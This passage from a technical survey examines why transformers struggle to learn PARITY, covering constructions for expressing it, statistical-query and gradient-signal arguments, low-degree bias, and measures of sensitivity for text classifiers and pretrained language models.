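Chiang and Cholak's position encoding, i/n, depends on the length of the string, which is not available at a decoder's early positions. Later constructions do not need the length, though the first ones had other requirements. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), by Kozachinskiy and Steifer, uses an encoding that does not depend on length. Yang and colleagues (2025) found a two-layer construction that works in decoders, but it uses hard attention and layer normalisation with ε = 0. Hahn's theorem rules out computing parity with hard attention that picks a single position, so theirs presumably splits its weight among tied positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' 2026 construction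 avoids all these assumptions but needs four layers.

| Construction | Layers | Attention | Works in decoders | Position encoding | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | soft | no | depends on length | only for confidence, with ε = 0 |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* | 3 | soft | no | same at all lengths, no stated limit on growth | none |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard | yes | only a start token | required, with ε = 0 |
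| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | soft | yes | same at all lengths, grows polynomially | none |

The four-layer network uses the same basic idea as Chiang and Cholak's. It first splits the positions into an even number of interleaved groups and adds a 1 to each, so that every group has at least one 1 but not too many. Because the number of groups is even, the added 1s don't change the parity. Two layers then turn each group's count of 1s into attention scores that peak at the position whose number equals the count. The last layer reads the +1 or −1 stored at that position and combines the results across groups. On long strings, the peak score exceeds all others by on the order of n<sup>6</sup>, so nearly all the attention weight falls on one position and the answer is confident without layer normalisation. This is consistent with Hahn's bound, which holds A fixed, because here the scores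 grow with the length of the string. But the position encoding includes the tenth power of the position, which is 10<sup>30</sup> at position 1,000. The paper also gives no evidence that training would find such a solution.

### Expressing a function and learning it

As a prediction about training, the 1/n bound overstates the difficulty of some functions. Because it applies to each individual token, it suggests that FIRST should be hard too, as Hahn and Rofin observe, yet transformers learn FIRST well. One reason is that the constant in the bound grows like e<sup>2A</sup>. With A = 5, one token can have 96 percent of a head's weight among 1,000 tokens, which is enough for FIRST. The bound limits the effect of one token at a time, so it does not distinguish FIRST from PARITY, which depends on every token at once. A head cannot give a large share of its weight to every token, because the weights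 add up to 1.

The bound better predicts how transformers behave on very long strings. Chiang and Cholak's networks failed on FIRST when the test strings were much longer than the training strings. Kövér and colleagues conclude from their theory that both FIRST and PARITY become unlearnable on long enough inputs.

The same goes for the cat answers, which resemble FIRST more than PARITY. Once earlier layers have identified the word that matters, a head can put most of its attention weight on that word, so the 1/n bound gives little reason to expect the near-tie in the answers' scores.

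Theories of what transformers can express understate how hard PARITY is for them to learn. Hahn and Rofin show that PARITY has simple descriptions in several formalisms that researchers use to characterise soft attention, including RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers. This would suggest that transformers should learn it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also treats PARITY as expressible by transformers but hard for them to learn.

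Chiang and Cholak ask separately whether a network can recognise a language, whether it can do so with low cross-entropy, and whether it can learn to do so. Their construction without layer normalisation recognises PARITY, but not with low cross-entropy. Adding layer normalisation with ε set to zero achieves both. The 2026 lower bound shows that a one-layer transformer of fixed size must fail on long strings, but it does not explain why Chiang and Cholak's trained networks, which had two layers, did not learn PARITY.

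## The view that gradient training cannot find high-degree patterns

Some researchers attribute the failures on PARITY to training. On this view, suitable weights may exist, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, gets almost no information about where they are. The argument applies to many kinds of network, so it does not by itself explain why transformers and LSTMs differ.

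### No partial credit

Suppose the label is the parity of a set S of four bits among 40, and a learner has to find out which four. With bits written as +1 and −1, the label is the product of the bits in S. The learner can test a guess T by averaging the label times the product of the bits in T. Any bit in both sets appears twice and cancels, because its square is 1, which leaves only the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets (written S △ T):

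$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\in T}x_i\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\in S\triangle T}x_i\Big]=\begin{cases}1 & T=S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If any bits are left over, their product is +1 on half the strings and −1 on the other half, so the average is zero. A guess with three of the four bits right agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. The product of the bits in any smaller subset of S has zero correlation with the label, so the learner gets no signal until it tests all four bits together.

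Finding the right one of the 91,390 possible subsets takes few examples. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so after 24 examples the expected number left is about 0.005. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that an algorithm that treats the examples as linear equations can solve the problem efficiently if the labels contain no noise. The difficulty is computational and affects learners that work with averages.

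A model can often reduce its loss by learning only part of a distinction in text. For example, a safety classifier can learn that "bleach" makes a harmful label more likely before it learns anything about "never" and "always". Those two words are weak evidence of harm by themselves, but their effect depends on only a few other words.

### The cost of learning from averages

Michael Kearns's statistical-query model describes such learners. The learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function q(x,y) with values between −1 and 1, asks for its average, and gets an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since each update is an average over examples. The cost of finding a parity follows in three steps:

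1. Since y is either +1 or −1, any q splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form y·g(x). Only the average of y·g(x) depends on S, and it equals the Fourier coefficient of g on S.
2. The squares of g's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets have a coefficient larger than τ.
3. For every other subset, zero is an acceptable answer for that average. A query may therefore rule out no more than 1/τ² subsets.

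The number of queries times 1/τ² must therefore be at least about the number of candidate subsets, which grows like n<sup>k</sup> for fixed k. With τ = 0.1, finding four bits among 40 takes about 914 queries. Each query takes roughly 100 examples, since it estimates an average to within 0.1, so the total is about 91,000 examples. With τ = 0.01, about ten queries are enough, but each takes 10,000 examples, so the total is similar. Doubling the length to 80 bits raises the number of subsets to about 1.6 million, and doubling the subset to eight bits among 40 raises it to about 77 million.

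Only one subset contains all 40 bits, so this count doesn't explain why PARITY itself is hard. The search is large only if the learner must also consider the smaller subsets, which number about 1.1 trillion. Showing that one known parity is hard requires a separate proof. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Shoshani and Shamir (2025) gave one for networks with a single hidden layer, with a guarantee of failure that grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity.

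### Progress behind a flat loss

Networks can learn small sparse parities. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks without attention, on the parity of two, three or four bits among 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Transformers were less robust and needed batches of at least 16 examples. In most cases the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

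Barak and colleagues found evidence that their networks did not find the answer by random search, although random search would produce the same flat curve. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, but none of their million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

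Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal about which bits matter. A single neuron whose weights all start at 1 is active when at least half the bits are +1. Up to a sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of the label times x<sub>i</sub>, counting only strings on which the neuron is active. The label is the product of the k relevant bits, so multiplying by x<sub>i</sub> removes bit i from the product if it is relevant and adds it if it isn't. The gradient is therefore half of one of MAJORITY's Fourier coefficients, on a subset of size k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for irrelevant ones. With four relevant bits among 41 (an odd number avoids ties), the gradients are about 0.0016 for relevant bits and 0.00013 for irrelevant ones, so the relevant weights initially move about 12 times as fast.

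The signal weakens quickly as the subset grows. With two relevant bits, random error in the gradient falls to the size of the signal after about 130 examples. With four it takes about 190,000, and with six about 29 million. Training doesn't require that many in a single batch, because small weight changes add up over many steps. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight kept growing while the loss was flat.

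A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that training will never succeed. A transformer still at chance on 40-bit PARITY when training stops may be making progress too slowly for the loss to show it. However, these experiments covered at most four relevant bits.

### A preference for low degree on unseen inputs

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, asked what networks learn when the training data fit several rules. In one test, the label was the product of two bits among 15, but the two bits were never both −1 in training. On the three combinations that remained,

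$$x_0x_1 = x_0+x_1-1 .$$

The left side has degree 2 and the right side degree 1. A transformer encoder learned a function very close to the right side. On the unseen combination, that function gives −3, while the correct answer is +1. In terms of zeros and ones, the network had learned OR instead of two-bit parity. A text classifier with the same bias, trained on sentences with at most one negation, would treat a double negation as more negative than a single one.

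Abbe and colleagues expect a network to learn the function that fits the data with the least Fourier weight on the largest subsets, then the least on the next largest, and so on. They prove this for a network with random, fixed features that trains only its output weights. The square of a typical feature's coefficient on a subset of size k shrinks like d<sup>−k</sup>, where d is the number of input bits. Larger subsets therefore need larger output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. With 15 bits, each extra bit in a subset raises the required squared weights by a factor of about 15.

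The evidence for transformers is experimental and has exceptions. When Abbe and colleagues let each position attend only to earlier ones, as in a decoder, and removed the position encodings, the models kept about half of the high-degree term for two of eight placements of the relevant bits. With position encodings, they kept no more than 17 percent for any placement. Abbe and colleagues also cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose transformers did not learn the lowest-degree solution for an AND of all the input bits. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that the preference weakens when inputs can take more than two values, which is probably the most important exception for text.

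These results don't settle whether networks prefer low degree or low sensitivity. On two bits, OR has an average sensitivity of 1 and parity has an average sensitivity of 2, so both preferences predict the same error.

An experiment with the order of training examples gives more direct evidence that search is an obstacle. An MLP failed to learn 30-bit PARITY even from 100,000 examples, but the same MLP learned it when training started with strings that had at most one −1 and gradually admitted strings with more. The network could therefore represent PARITY, but training on the original examples did not find the weights. Single bits correlate with the label on strings with few −1s, which gives training a signal that uniformly random strings don't provide.

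### Low degree first, in a simplified transformer

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about the speed of learning. When a network is very wide and its weights barely move, training behaves like a linear method that compares inputs with a fixed similarity function, the kernel. For the transformers in Proposition 2.1, the kernel depends only on the number of positions where two bit strings agree. Applying such a kernel to the parity of any subset of the bits returns the same parity multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue. Gradient descent learns each parity at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so a parity with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes about ten times as long to learn.

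The eigenvalue μ<sub>k</sub> depends only on the size k of the subset, and the proposition puts the sizes in two separate orders:

$$\mu_0\ge\mu_2\ge\mu_4\ge\cdots,\qquad \mu_1\ge\mu_3\ge\mu_5\ge\cdots$$

The result implies that a 40-bit parity is learned no faster than a four-bit one, and a five-bit parity no faster than a three-bit one. It doesn't compare even sizes with odd ones, so it doesn't imply that a single bit is easier to learn than a pair.

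The proof covers only linear attention, which uses the raw attention scores without the exponentials of ordinary soft attention. It builds on Yang and Salman's 2020 analysis of neural networks in general, so it gives no reason to expect transformers to have a stronger bias toward low-sensitivity functions than other architectures. A fixed kernel also cannot explain why networks of modest size learn sparse parities, which depend on only k of n input bits. Barak and colleagues show that fitting all of these parities with fixed features requires on the order of n<sup>k</sup> features, but the much smaller networks they trained succeeded by changing their features.

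### Transformers, MLPs and the variety of examples

Paren compared a small transformer decoder with an MLP on parities in which half of the bits were relevant. In the basic experiment, both trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples. The MLP improved with more data, reliably learning parity on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit strings from 80,000. The transformer also learned parity on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples but did worse with more. When every example was new, it failed on strings longer than ten bits.

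The table gives the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings with nine relevant bits. In the last two columns, the number of training steps grew with the dataset, so the network saw each example about 320 times.

| Distinct training examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, scaled steps | Test, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
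| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not reported | not reported | 100% | 100% |
| unlimited | 50.0% | 50.0% | not reported | not reported |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised its training set. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit even the training set in 10,000 steps, but it learned the rule perfectly in 100,000 steps, so 10,000 had been too few. Having more distinct examples still slowed training when the number of steps grew with the data. On 22-bit strings, training accuracy reached 90.4 percent with 24,000 examples, but only 77.1 percent with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. Test accuracy was higher with the larger set, at 70.2 percent against 59.7 percent.

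Paren also varied how often the parity matched the label. The transformer handled this noise better than the MLP, but handled longer parities worse. In another test, five easy features each matched the label 60 percent of the time, and one harder parity always matched it. A majority vote of the easy features is right about 68 percent of the time, so perfect accuracy requires the hard feature. With 8,000 examples, both networks memorised the training set and struggled to use the hard feature once it had ten or more bits (14 or more when the easy features had only two bits each). With unlimited fresh examples, the MLP improved but the transformer often did worse.

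The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two networks also differed in learning rate, regularisation and size. But size alone doesn't explain the transformer's difficulty, since it had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP in the main experiments. In a smaller test on fresh examples, an MLP with 2,000 parameters learned 18-bit strings, while a transformer with 40,000 struggled with 8-bit ones.

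The statistical-query bound doesn't predict that a greater variety of examples slows training, because the number of candidate subsets doesn't depend on the number of examples. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) attribute the faster training on small samples to chance imbalances in the data, which make some layers grow faster than others and help the network learn useful features. Training on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, so the imbalances can help without containing any information about the parity.

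They found the effect in MLPs too, which conflicts with Paren's contrast. On the parity of six bits among 20, an MLP needed 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 strings. They mostly trained MLPs with plain gradient descent, whereas Paren used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. Adjusting the initial weights or learning rates of individual layers shrank the effect substantially, so some of the difficulty of parity comes from the training setup.

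### Search or steepness

Hahn and Rofin's theorem suggests a rival explanation, which is that sensitive functions are hard for transformers because they sit in sharp minima. This parameter-space view and the search view imply different rankings of parities. The first, fourth and fifth rows of the table are from Bhattamishra and colleagues, and the rest are Paren's results when training steps grew with the data.

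| Relevant bits | Candidate subsets of that size | Average sensitivity | Result for transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 91,390 | 4 | learned |
| 9 of 18 | 48,620 | 9 | learned from 80,000 examples but not 24,000 |
| 11 of 22 | 705,432 | 11 | 70 percent accuracy from 240,000 examples |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 20 | learned |
| 40 of 40 | 1 | 40 | not learned |

The networks and training budgets differed, so only large contrasts mean much. Parity over 11 of 22 bits was harder to learn than parity over all 20 of 20, although its sensitivity is lower. The number of possible subsets predicts this order, perhaps because a network that treats all positions alike doesn't have to find the relevant ones. But that number is the same for 20-bit and 40-bit PARITY, and the longer one was harder, as sensitivity predicts.

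LSTMs' success on 40-bit PARITY is a problem for the general form of the search view. Defenders of this view can reply that an LSTM only has to find a degree-2 pattern that combines its stored bit with the next bit. The relevant degree would then depend on the architecture, and defenders would need to explain how to measure it for a transformer. This result is less of a problem for the parameter-space view, because Hahn and Rofin's theorem is specifically about transformers.

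Neither view fully explains the opposite result on sparse parity, which transformers learn and LSTMs mostly don't on strings of more than 20 bits, because the number of subsets and the sensitivity are the same for both designs. The parameter-space view allows the transformer to succeed, since a sensitivity of only 4 is too low for Hahn and Rofin's theorem to imply a sharp minimum, and the search view explains why training still takes a long time. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found that transformers also learned the parity of four bits among 20 more often than LSTMs when random flips corrupted the inputs. Such flips hide high-degree patterns from any learner. If each bit flips with probability p, the correlation between a parity of k bits and the label shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)<sup>k</sup>. At p = 0.1, the factor is 0.41 for four bits and 0.0001 for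 40.

The search view explains the results better than sensitivity does when the string gets longer but the number of relevant bits stays the same. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned functions of five bits among 50 but not among 100. The average sensitivity is at most 5 in both cases, while the number of possible five-bit subsets rises from 2.1 million to 75 million. Length seems to matter less than subset size, as the n<sup>k</sup> scaling implies. With four relevant bits, Paren found that going from 14 to 20 bits usually made little difference, and this change raises the number of subsets only from 1,001 to 4,845. When half the bits are relevant, the same change raises the number from 3,432 to 184,756.

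Changing the training signal can make a task learnable without changing its sensitivity, which also supports the search view. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a graph-search task at least as hard as parity and found little support for the idea that sensitivity made it hard to learn. Frydenlund made the task learnable by changing the supervision to break it into smaller steps.

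A transformer learning 40-bit PARITY probably faces both obstacles. Random strings give it almost no guidance toward a solution, and Chiang and Cholak's experiment with a single weight suggests that gradient descent would have difficulty returning to their solution even from nearby. Better guidance, such as the training order that helped the MLP, addresses only the first obstacle.

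## Whether average sensitivity is the right measure for text

A bit can be changed in only one way, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 49,999 ways to replace "never" in "never mix bleach and ammonia". A few replacements, such as "always", give a sentence that deserves a different label, but most give nonsense like "Tuesday mix bleach and ammonia", which has no right label. A random replacement will therefore almost never test the edit that matters. Averaging over all inputs fails for a similar reason, because nearly all sequences of random tokens are gibberish and the average would mostly describe how a model treats them.

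Researchers have tried several substitutes for the bit flip, including plausible rewordings, noise added to a token's vector, and masked words. These measure different things, and results conflict on whether transformers have low sensitivity on text.

### Plausible rewordings

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, consider only replacements that are likely in natural text. Let f(x) be the label of text x on a scale from −1 to 1, and let P be a set of positions. They keep the words outside P, redraw the words in P from the distribution of natural text, and take the variance of the label:

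$$s(f,x,P)=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\mid X\text{ agrees with }x\text{ outside }P\big).$$

If a share q of the replacements gives one label and the rest give the other, the variance is 4q(1 − q), which peaks at 1 when the labels are equally likely. On uniformly random bits, a position contributes 1 if flipping it changes the label and 0 if not, so the sum over positions is the ordinary sensitivity.

In the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all ten replacements that a language model proposed for one adjective were positive, so the variance was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" ranged from "bleak" to "beautiful", and the variance was 0.58.

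Replacing the whole phrase "gorgeous, witty, seductive" could make the first review negative, even though replacing one adjective doesn't. To allow for this, block sensitivity divides the text into non-overlapping blocks and uses the division with the largest total:

$$bs(f,x)=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}s(f,x,P_i).$$

Block sensitivity is roughly the number of separate parts of the text that could each change the label. The whole text can count as a single block, so if a task's labels are evenly split, every input has a block sensitivity of about 1 or more. The "gorgeous" movie review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, which is about as low as a review can have, while the "painfully funny ode" review has 1.88.

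Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks. A language model called XLNet proposed the replacements, and for most tasks RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, supplied the labels. They tried only some of the possible blocks, so the estimates are lower bounds. In simple text classification, such as judging the sentiment of a review, most inputs came out below 3. Deciding whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates (the QQP dataset) had similarly low sensitivity. The highest averages were for three tasks:

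- RTE, which asks whether one passage implies another
- MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases
- WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to

In one RTE example, the models found five separate parts of the text where a change could break the implication.

As texts got longer, sensitivity levelled off for simple classification but kept rising for the harder tasks. This difference matters because the theorems about long inputs concern functions whose sensitivity grows with length. In this respect, judging sentiment seems closer to a junta than to PARITY, and judging implication may fall between the two.

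Block sensitivity predicted which tasks were hard for simple models. Hahn and colleagues prove that if a classifier averages features that each depend on k neighbouring words, its block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k² regardless of text length, where C limits the size of the features and L limits how steeply the output responds to them. On tasks with higher block sensitivity, simple models tended to improve less over always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining. For RoBERTa it was −0.05, so pretraining seems to have largely removed this relationship across tasks.

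Pretraining didn't remove the relationship between sensitivity and errors within a task. On movie reviews, each extra unit of block sensitivity cut RoBERTa's odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of what they were, which would lower accuracy from 95 percent to 83 percent. This is some evidence that even a pretrained transformer does worse on sensitive inputs. But RoBERTa also supplied the labels for the sensitivity estimates, so if its predictions for a review change easily, the review will tend to look sensitive and RoBERTa will tend to misclassify it. Sensitive reviews also tended to mix praise and criticism, which may make them hard for any reader.

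Using a model to measure a task can also make the task look too insensitive, because the model may miss distinctions. An LSTM that was at chance on RTE, for example, gave a block sensitivity of about 0.5 for every input. Hahn and colleagues therefore asked people to label the reworded texts. The human-based estimates correlated strongly with RoBERTa's on both movie reviews (0.85) and RTE (0.91). On RTE, the human-based estimates were lower than RoBERTa's, so RoBERTa had not made that task look too insensitive. People called between 11 and 18 percent of the rewordings nonsense, so the language model only partly solved the problem of unnatural text.

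For sharp failures, the main limitation of block sensitivity is that it gives little weight to unlikely edits, so a text can have low block sensitivity and still be one word away from a text with the opposite label. If a language model proposes "entanglement" in place of "superposition" once in a hundred tries, and none of its other proposals change the label, that word adds only 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04, to the block sensitivity.

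### Noise in one token's vector

Vasudeva and colleagues perturb the embedding, the vector that stands for a token inside the network. For a text X with T tokens and embeddings e<sub>i</sub>, their measure is

$$S(f)=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[\operatorname{sign} f(X)\neq\operatorname{sign} f(X^{(i)})\big]\right],$$

where X<sup>(i)</sup> has e<sub>i</sub> + ξ in place of e<sub>i</sub>, and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each entry. This is the chance that noise on one randomly chosen token changes the predicted label. They prefer it to swapping in a random token because that token may be far from the original, whereas noise lets the researcher control the size of the change.

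In their language experiments, however, the noise was large. They normalised each embedding, which gives its entries a variance of about 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. If the vectors of unrelated tokens are roughly uncorrelated, the noisy vector is about 2.7 times as far from the original as an unrelated token's vector (√15 against √2 per entry). They also tried a variance of 4, which still puts it 1.4 times as far away. So the measure mainly tests whether a prediction stays the same when noise overwhelms one token's embedding. A model could do well on that test and still fail to distinguish "never" from "always".

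### A few tokens or low sensitivity

Functions that depend on few inputs have low average sensitivity, so it is hard to tell whether transformers are biased toward low sensitivity or toward using few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues built a synthetic task to separate the two. Each label has one special token, which always appears with that label, and a larger set of ordinary tokens, which appear with both labels but more often with their own. A model can classify perfectly by detecting the special token or by checking which label's ordinary tokens are in the majority.

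Here they measured sensitivity by replacing tokens with random ones from the small vocabulary. The table gives the two main settings.

| Copies of the special token | Ordinary tokens for and against the label | Sensitivity of the special-token rule | Sensitivity of the counting rule | Rule the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 2 | 0 | 0.2878 | special token |
| 1 | 12 and 5 | 0.0339 | 0 | counting |

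A single replacement can remove the evidence if the text contains only one copy of the special token, but if it contains three, two remain and the label doesn't change. Similarly, a single replacement can overturn a majority of three to two, but not one of 12 to 5.

The researchers tested which rule a one-layer attention model had learned by giving test texts the special token of the wrong label. Accuracy fell to zero in the setting with three copies and stayed high in the setting with one, so the model used the rule that depends on few tokens only when that rule was also the less sensitive one. Six settings in their appendix, including these two, showed the same pattern.

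This is good evidence against a general preference for few tokens, but weaker evidence that the model prefers low sensitivity, because the less sensitive rule also had the stronger training signal. A linear classifier with one weight per token would show the effect of that signal after a single gradient step from zero. With three copies, the special tokens would contribute about 144 times as much to its logit as the ordinary tokens, while with one copy, the ordinary tokens would contribute about 2.5 times as much as the special token. This classifier would make the same choices as the attention model in both settings, so the test doesn't identify anything specific to transformers.

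### Two studies that disagree

In direct comparisons on real text, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers did not end training with lower sensitivity than LSTMs, but Vasudeva and colleagues found that they did.

| | Bhattamishra and colleagues | Vasudeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | sentiment of reviews (SST and IMDB) | whether two texts mean the same (MRPC and QQP) |
| Perturbation | random replacement words; embedding noise with variance 15 | noise with variance 15 on normalised embeddings |
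| Texts used for measurement | held-out texts | training texts, with similar results on held-out ones |
| Networks | one or two layers | RoBERTa design and LSTM, same number of layers, no pretraining |
| Final sensitivity | not lower for transformers | MRPC: 0.002 against 0.15 for the LSTM; QQP: 0.03 against 0.09 |

The two studies used the same noise variance, but the noise may not have been equally large relative to the embeddings. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe adding noise to the embedding but don't mention normalisation. If one network's embeddings grow larger in training, the same noise disturbs them less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bhattamishra and colleagues also found no advantage for transformers when they replaced words with random ones, and that test doesn't depend on a chosen noise level.

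The data seem a more likely cause. In sentiment analysis, a few words often determine the label, and both architectures may learn to rely on them. When the task is to compare two sentences, an LSTM has to keep the first in memory while it reads the second. Vasudeva and colleagues found that LSTMs were more sensitive to tokens near the end of the input, while transformers were about equally sensitive to most positions. This fits the explanation, but neither study measured sensitivity on both kinds of data, so the explanation remains a guess.

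The transformer's two values are also puzzling given the block sensitivities. Hahn and colleagues found that MRPC was among the most sensitive of their tasks and QQP among the less sensitive. The LSTM's values follow that order, but the transformer was 15 times less sensitive on MRPC than on QQP. It may have failed to respond to words that decide whether two MRPC sentences match. Or embedding noise may have little to do with the changes of meaning that block sensitivity measures. The sensitivity values alone don't show which explanation is right, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has zero sensitivity. Finding out would require testing the same network on minimal pairs.

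It is also unclear how much of this carries over to reward models, which usually start from pretrained language models. Vasudeva and colleagues compared pretrained networks, but on images. The transformer had a sensitivity of 0.019, and a convolutional network (a design that scans an image for local patterns) had 0.034. For networks trained from scratch on a smaller image dataset, the values were 0.005 and 0.083. The gap between the pretrained networks was much smaller, although the two comparisons used different datasets and noise levels.

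### Noise on every token at once

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure and propose perturbing all inputs together. For bits, take a random string X and make a copy Y that keeps each bit with probability ρ and redraws it otherwise. The noise stability of f is the average of f(X)f(Y), which has a simple form in terms of Fourier weights:

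$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)]=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2 .$$

At ρ = 0.9, FIRST has a stability of 0.9, a four-bit parity has 0.66 and 40-bit PARITY has 0.015. The slope of stability as a function of ρ, taken at ρ = 1, is exactly the average sensitivity, so on bits noise stability extends that measure and also shows how the weight is spread. For example, one score might have all its weight on four-bit subsets, while another has 90 percent on the constant term and 10 percent on the parity of 40 bits. Both have an average sensitivity of 4, but their stabilities at ρ = 0.9 are 0.66 and 0.90.

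For real-valued inputs, X is a Gaussian vector and

$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where Z is an independent Gaussian vector. Hermite polynomials take the place of the parities, and the formula keeps the same form. Haris and colleagues see this as an advantage because average sensitivity, in their view, doesn't extend naturally to real-valued inputs. They do acknowledge an alternative called geometric influence, which adds up the average size of the output's gradient with respect to each input. A Gaussian vector is no closer to natural text than a random token is, however, so noise stability doesn't solve that problem.

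Haris and colleagues' empirical objection is that average sensitivity doesn't explain how few tokens matter. By Friedgut's junta theorem, a Boolean function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on few bits, but the bound on the number of bits grows exponentially with the sensitivity. For texts of 256 tokens, they interpret this as allowing up to 1,024 tokens that each have at least a tenth of the total influence. They found only five to ten such tokens in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B.

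This comparison is weak because the theorem's limit of 1,024 tokens could not have been exceeded. The text has only 256 tokens, and at most ten of them can each have a tenth of the total influence. The concentration is still interesting, because no token would reach a tenth if all 256 mattered equally. Every token had some influence, but the first and last consistently had the most, which suggests that some of the concentration reflects position more than meaning.

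Noise stability does give tighter limits on high-degree behaviour. Noise shrinks any weight of degree T or more by a factor of at least ρ<sup>T</sup>. If the stability falls short of the total weight by a share δ, then

$$\text{share of weight at degree } T \text{ or more}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\rho^{T}}.$$

At ρ = 0.9, a 1 percent shortfall in noise stability means that at most 1.3 percent of the weight is at degree 15 or more. (This uses a corrected version of the paper's lemma, which has the wrong base for its logarithm and so gives a negative degree.) For RoBERTa, the upper limit on the weight at degree 15 or more was 0.19 when calculated from average sensitivity and 0.02 from noise stability. The two limits were 0.043 and 0.0157 for Gemma, and 0.003 and 0.0005 for GPT-2. The paper calls these figures percentages, but even if they are fractions of the total, at most 2 percent of the weight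 is at degree 15 or more by the noise-stability limits.

Haris and colleagues also rewarded networks during training for giving similar outputs on an input and a randomly corrupted copy. This cut the steps needed to learn addition modulo 113 from about 4,500 to 3,300, and a next-word prediction model reached high accuracy in about 75 percent fewer steps. Stability can help learning, but these experiments don't test whether the more stable models overlook small differences that matter.

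Vasudeva and colleagues had also tried noise on the whole input, but they reached the opposite conclusion. They prefer noise on single tokens because it separates transformers from other designs more clearly. For images, the convolutional network was about 17 times as sensitive as the transformer to noise on one patch, but only twice as sensitive to weaker noise on the whole image. For QQP, the gap was about the same either way. Because they chose the measure partly for the gap it produces, the size of that gap is weaker evidence for the bias.

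### Interactions among words in pretrained models

Another approach turns a text into a Boolean input by giving each word a bit that records whether it is visible or masked. The model's output is then a function of those bits. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compute a Fourier expansion around one text. In "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Methods that credit each word separately score both "never" and "fails" as positive. The Fourier expansion also has a degree-2 term for the pair.

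A text of 256 words has 2<sup>256</sup> possible subsets of words, so the method only works if few of them matter. Kang and colleagues report that the important subsets usually have fewer than five members. They tested a small sentiment classifier on reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about longer passages. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that about 200 Fourier coefficients matched the accuracy of the full approximation, even for reviews of 256 to 512 words. The approximation predicted model outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than one that gave each word a separate effect, so interactions between words matter.

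They also found that large interactions rarely occur alone. On sentiment analysis and image captioning, when a group of words was among the most important, the groups left after removing one word were too, more than 80 percent of the time. Sparse parity has none of these smaller terms, which is why learning only some of its relevant bits doesn't reduce the loss during gradient training. The interactions that these models learned from language mostly do have smaller terms that can reduce the loss on their own.

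Pretrained models behave like low-degree functions on average over masks. This agrees with the limits from noise stability and is the best evidence that the low-degree bias carries over from bit strings to language models. The models were small by 2026 standards, with at most eight billion parameters apart from a case study of GPT-4o mini.

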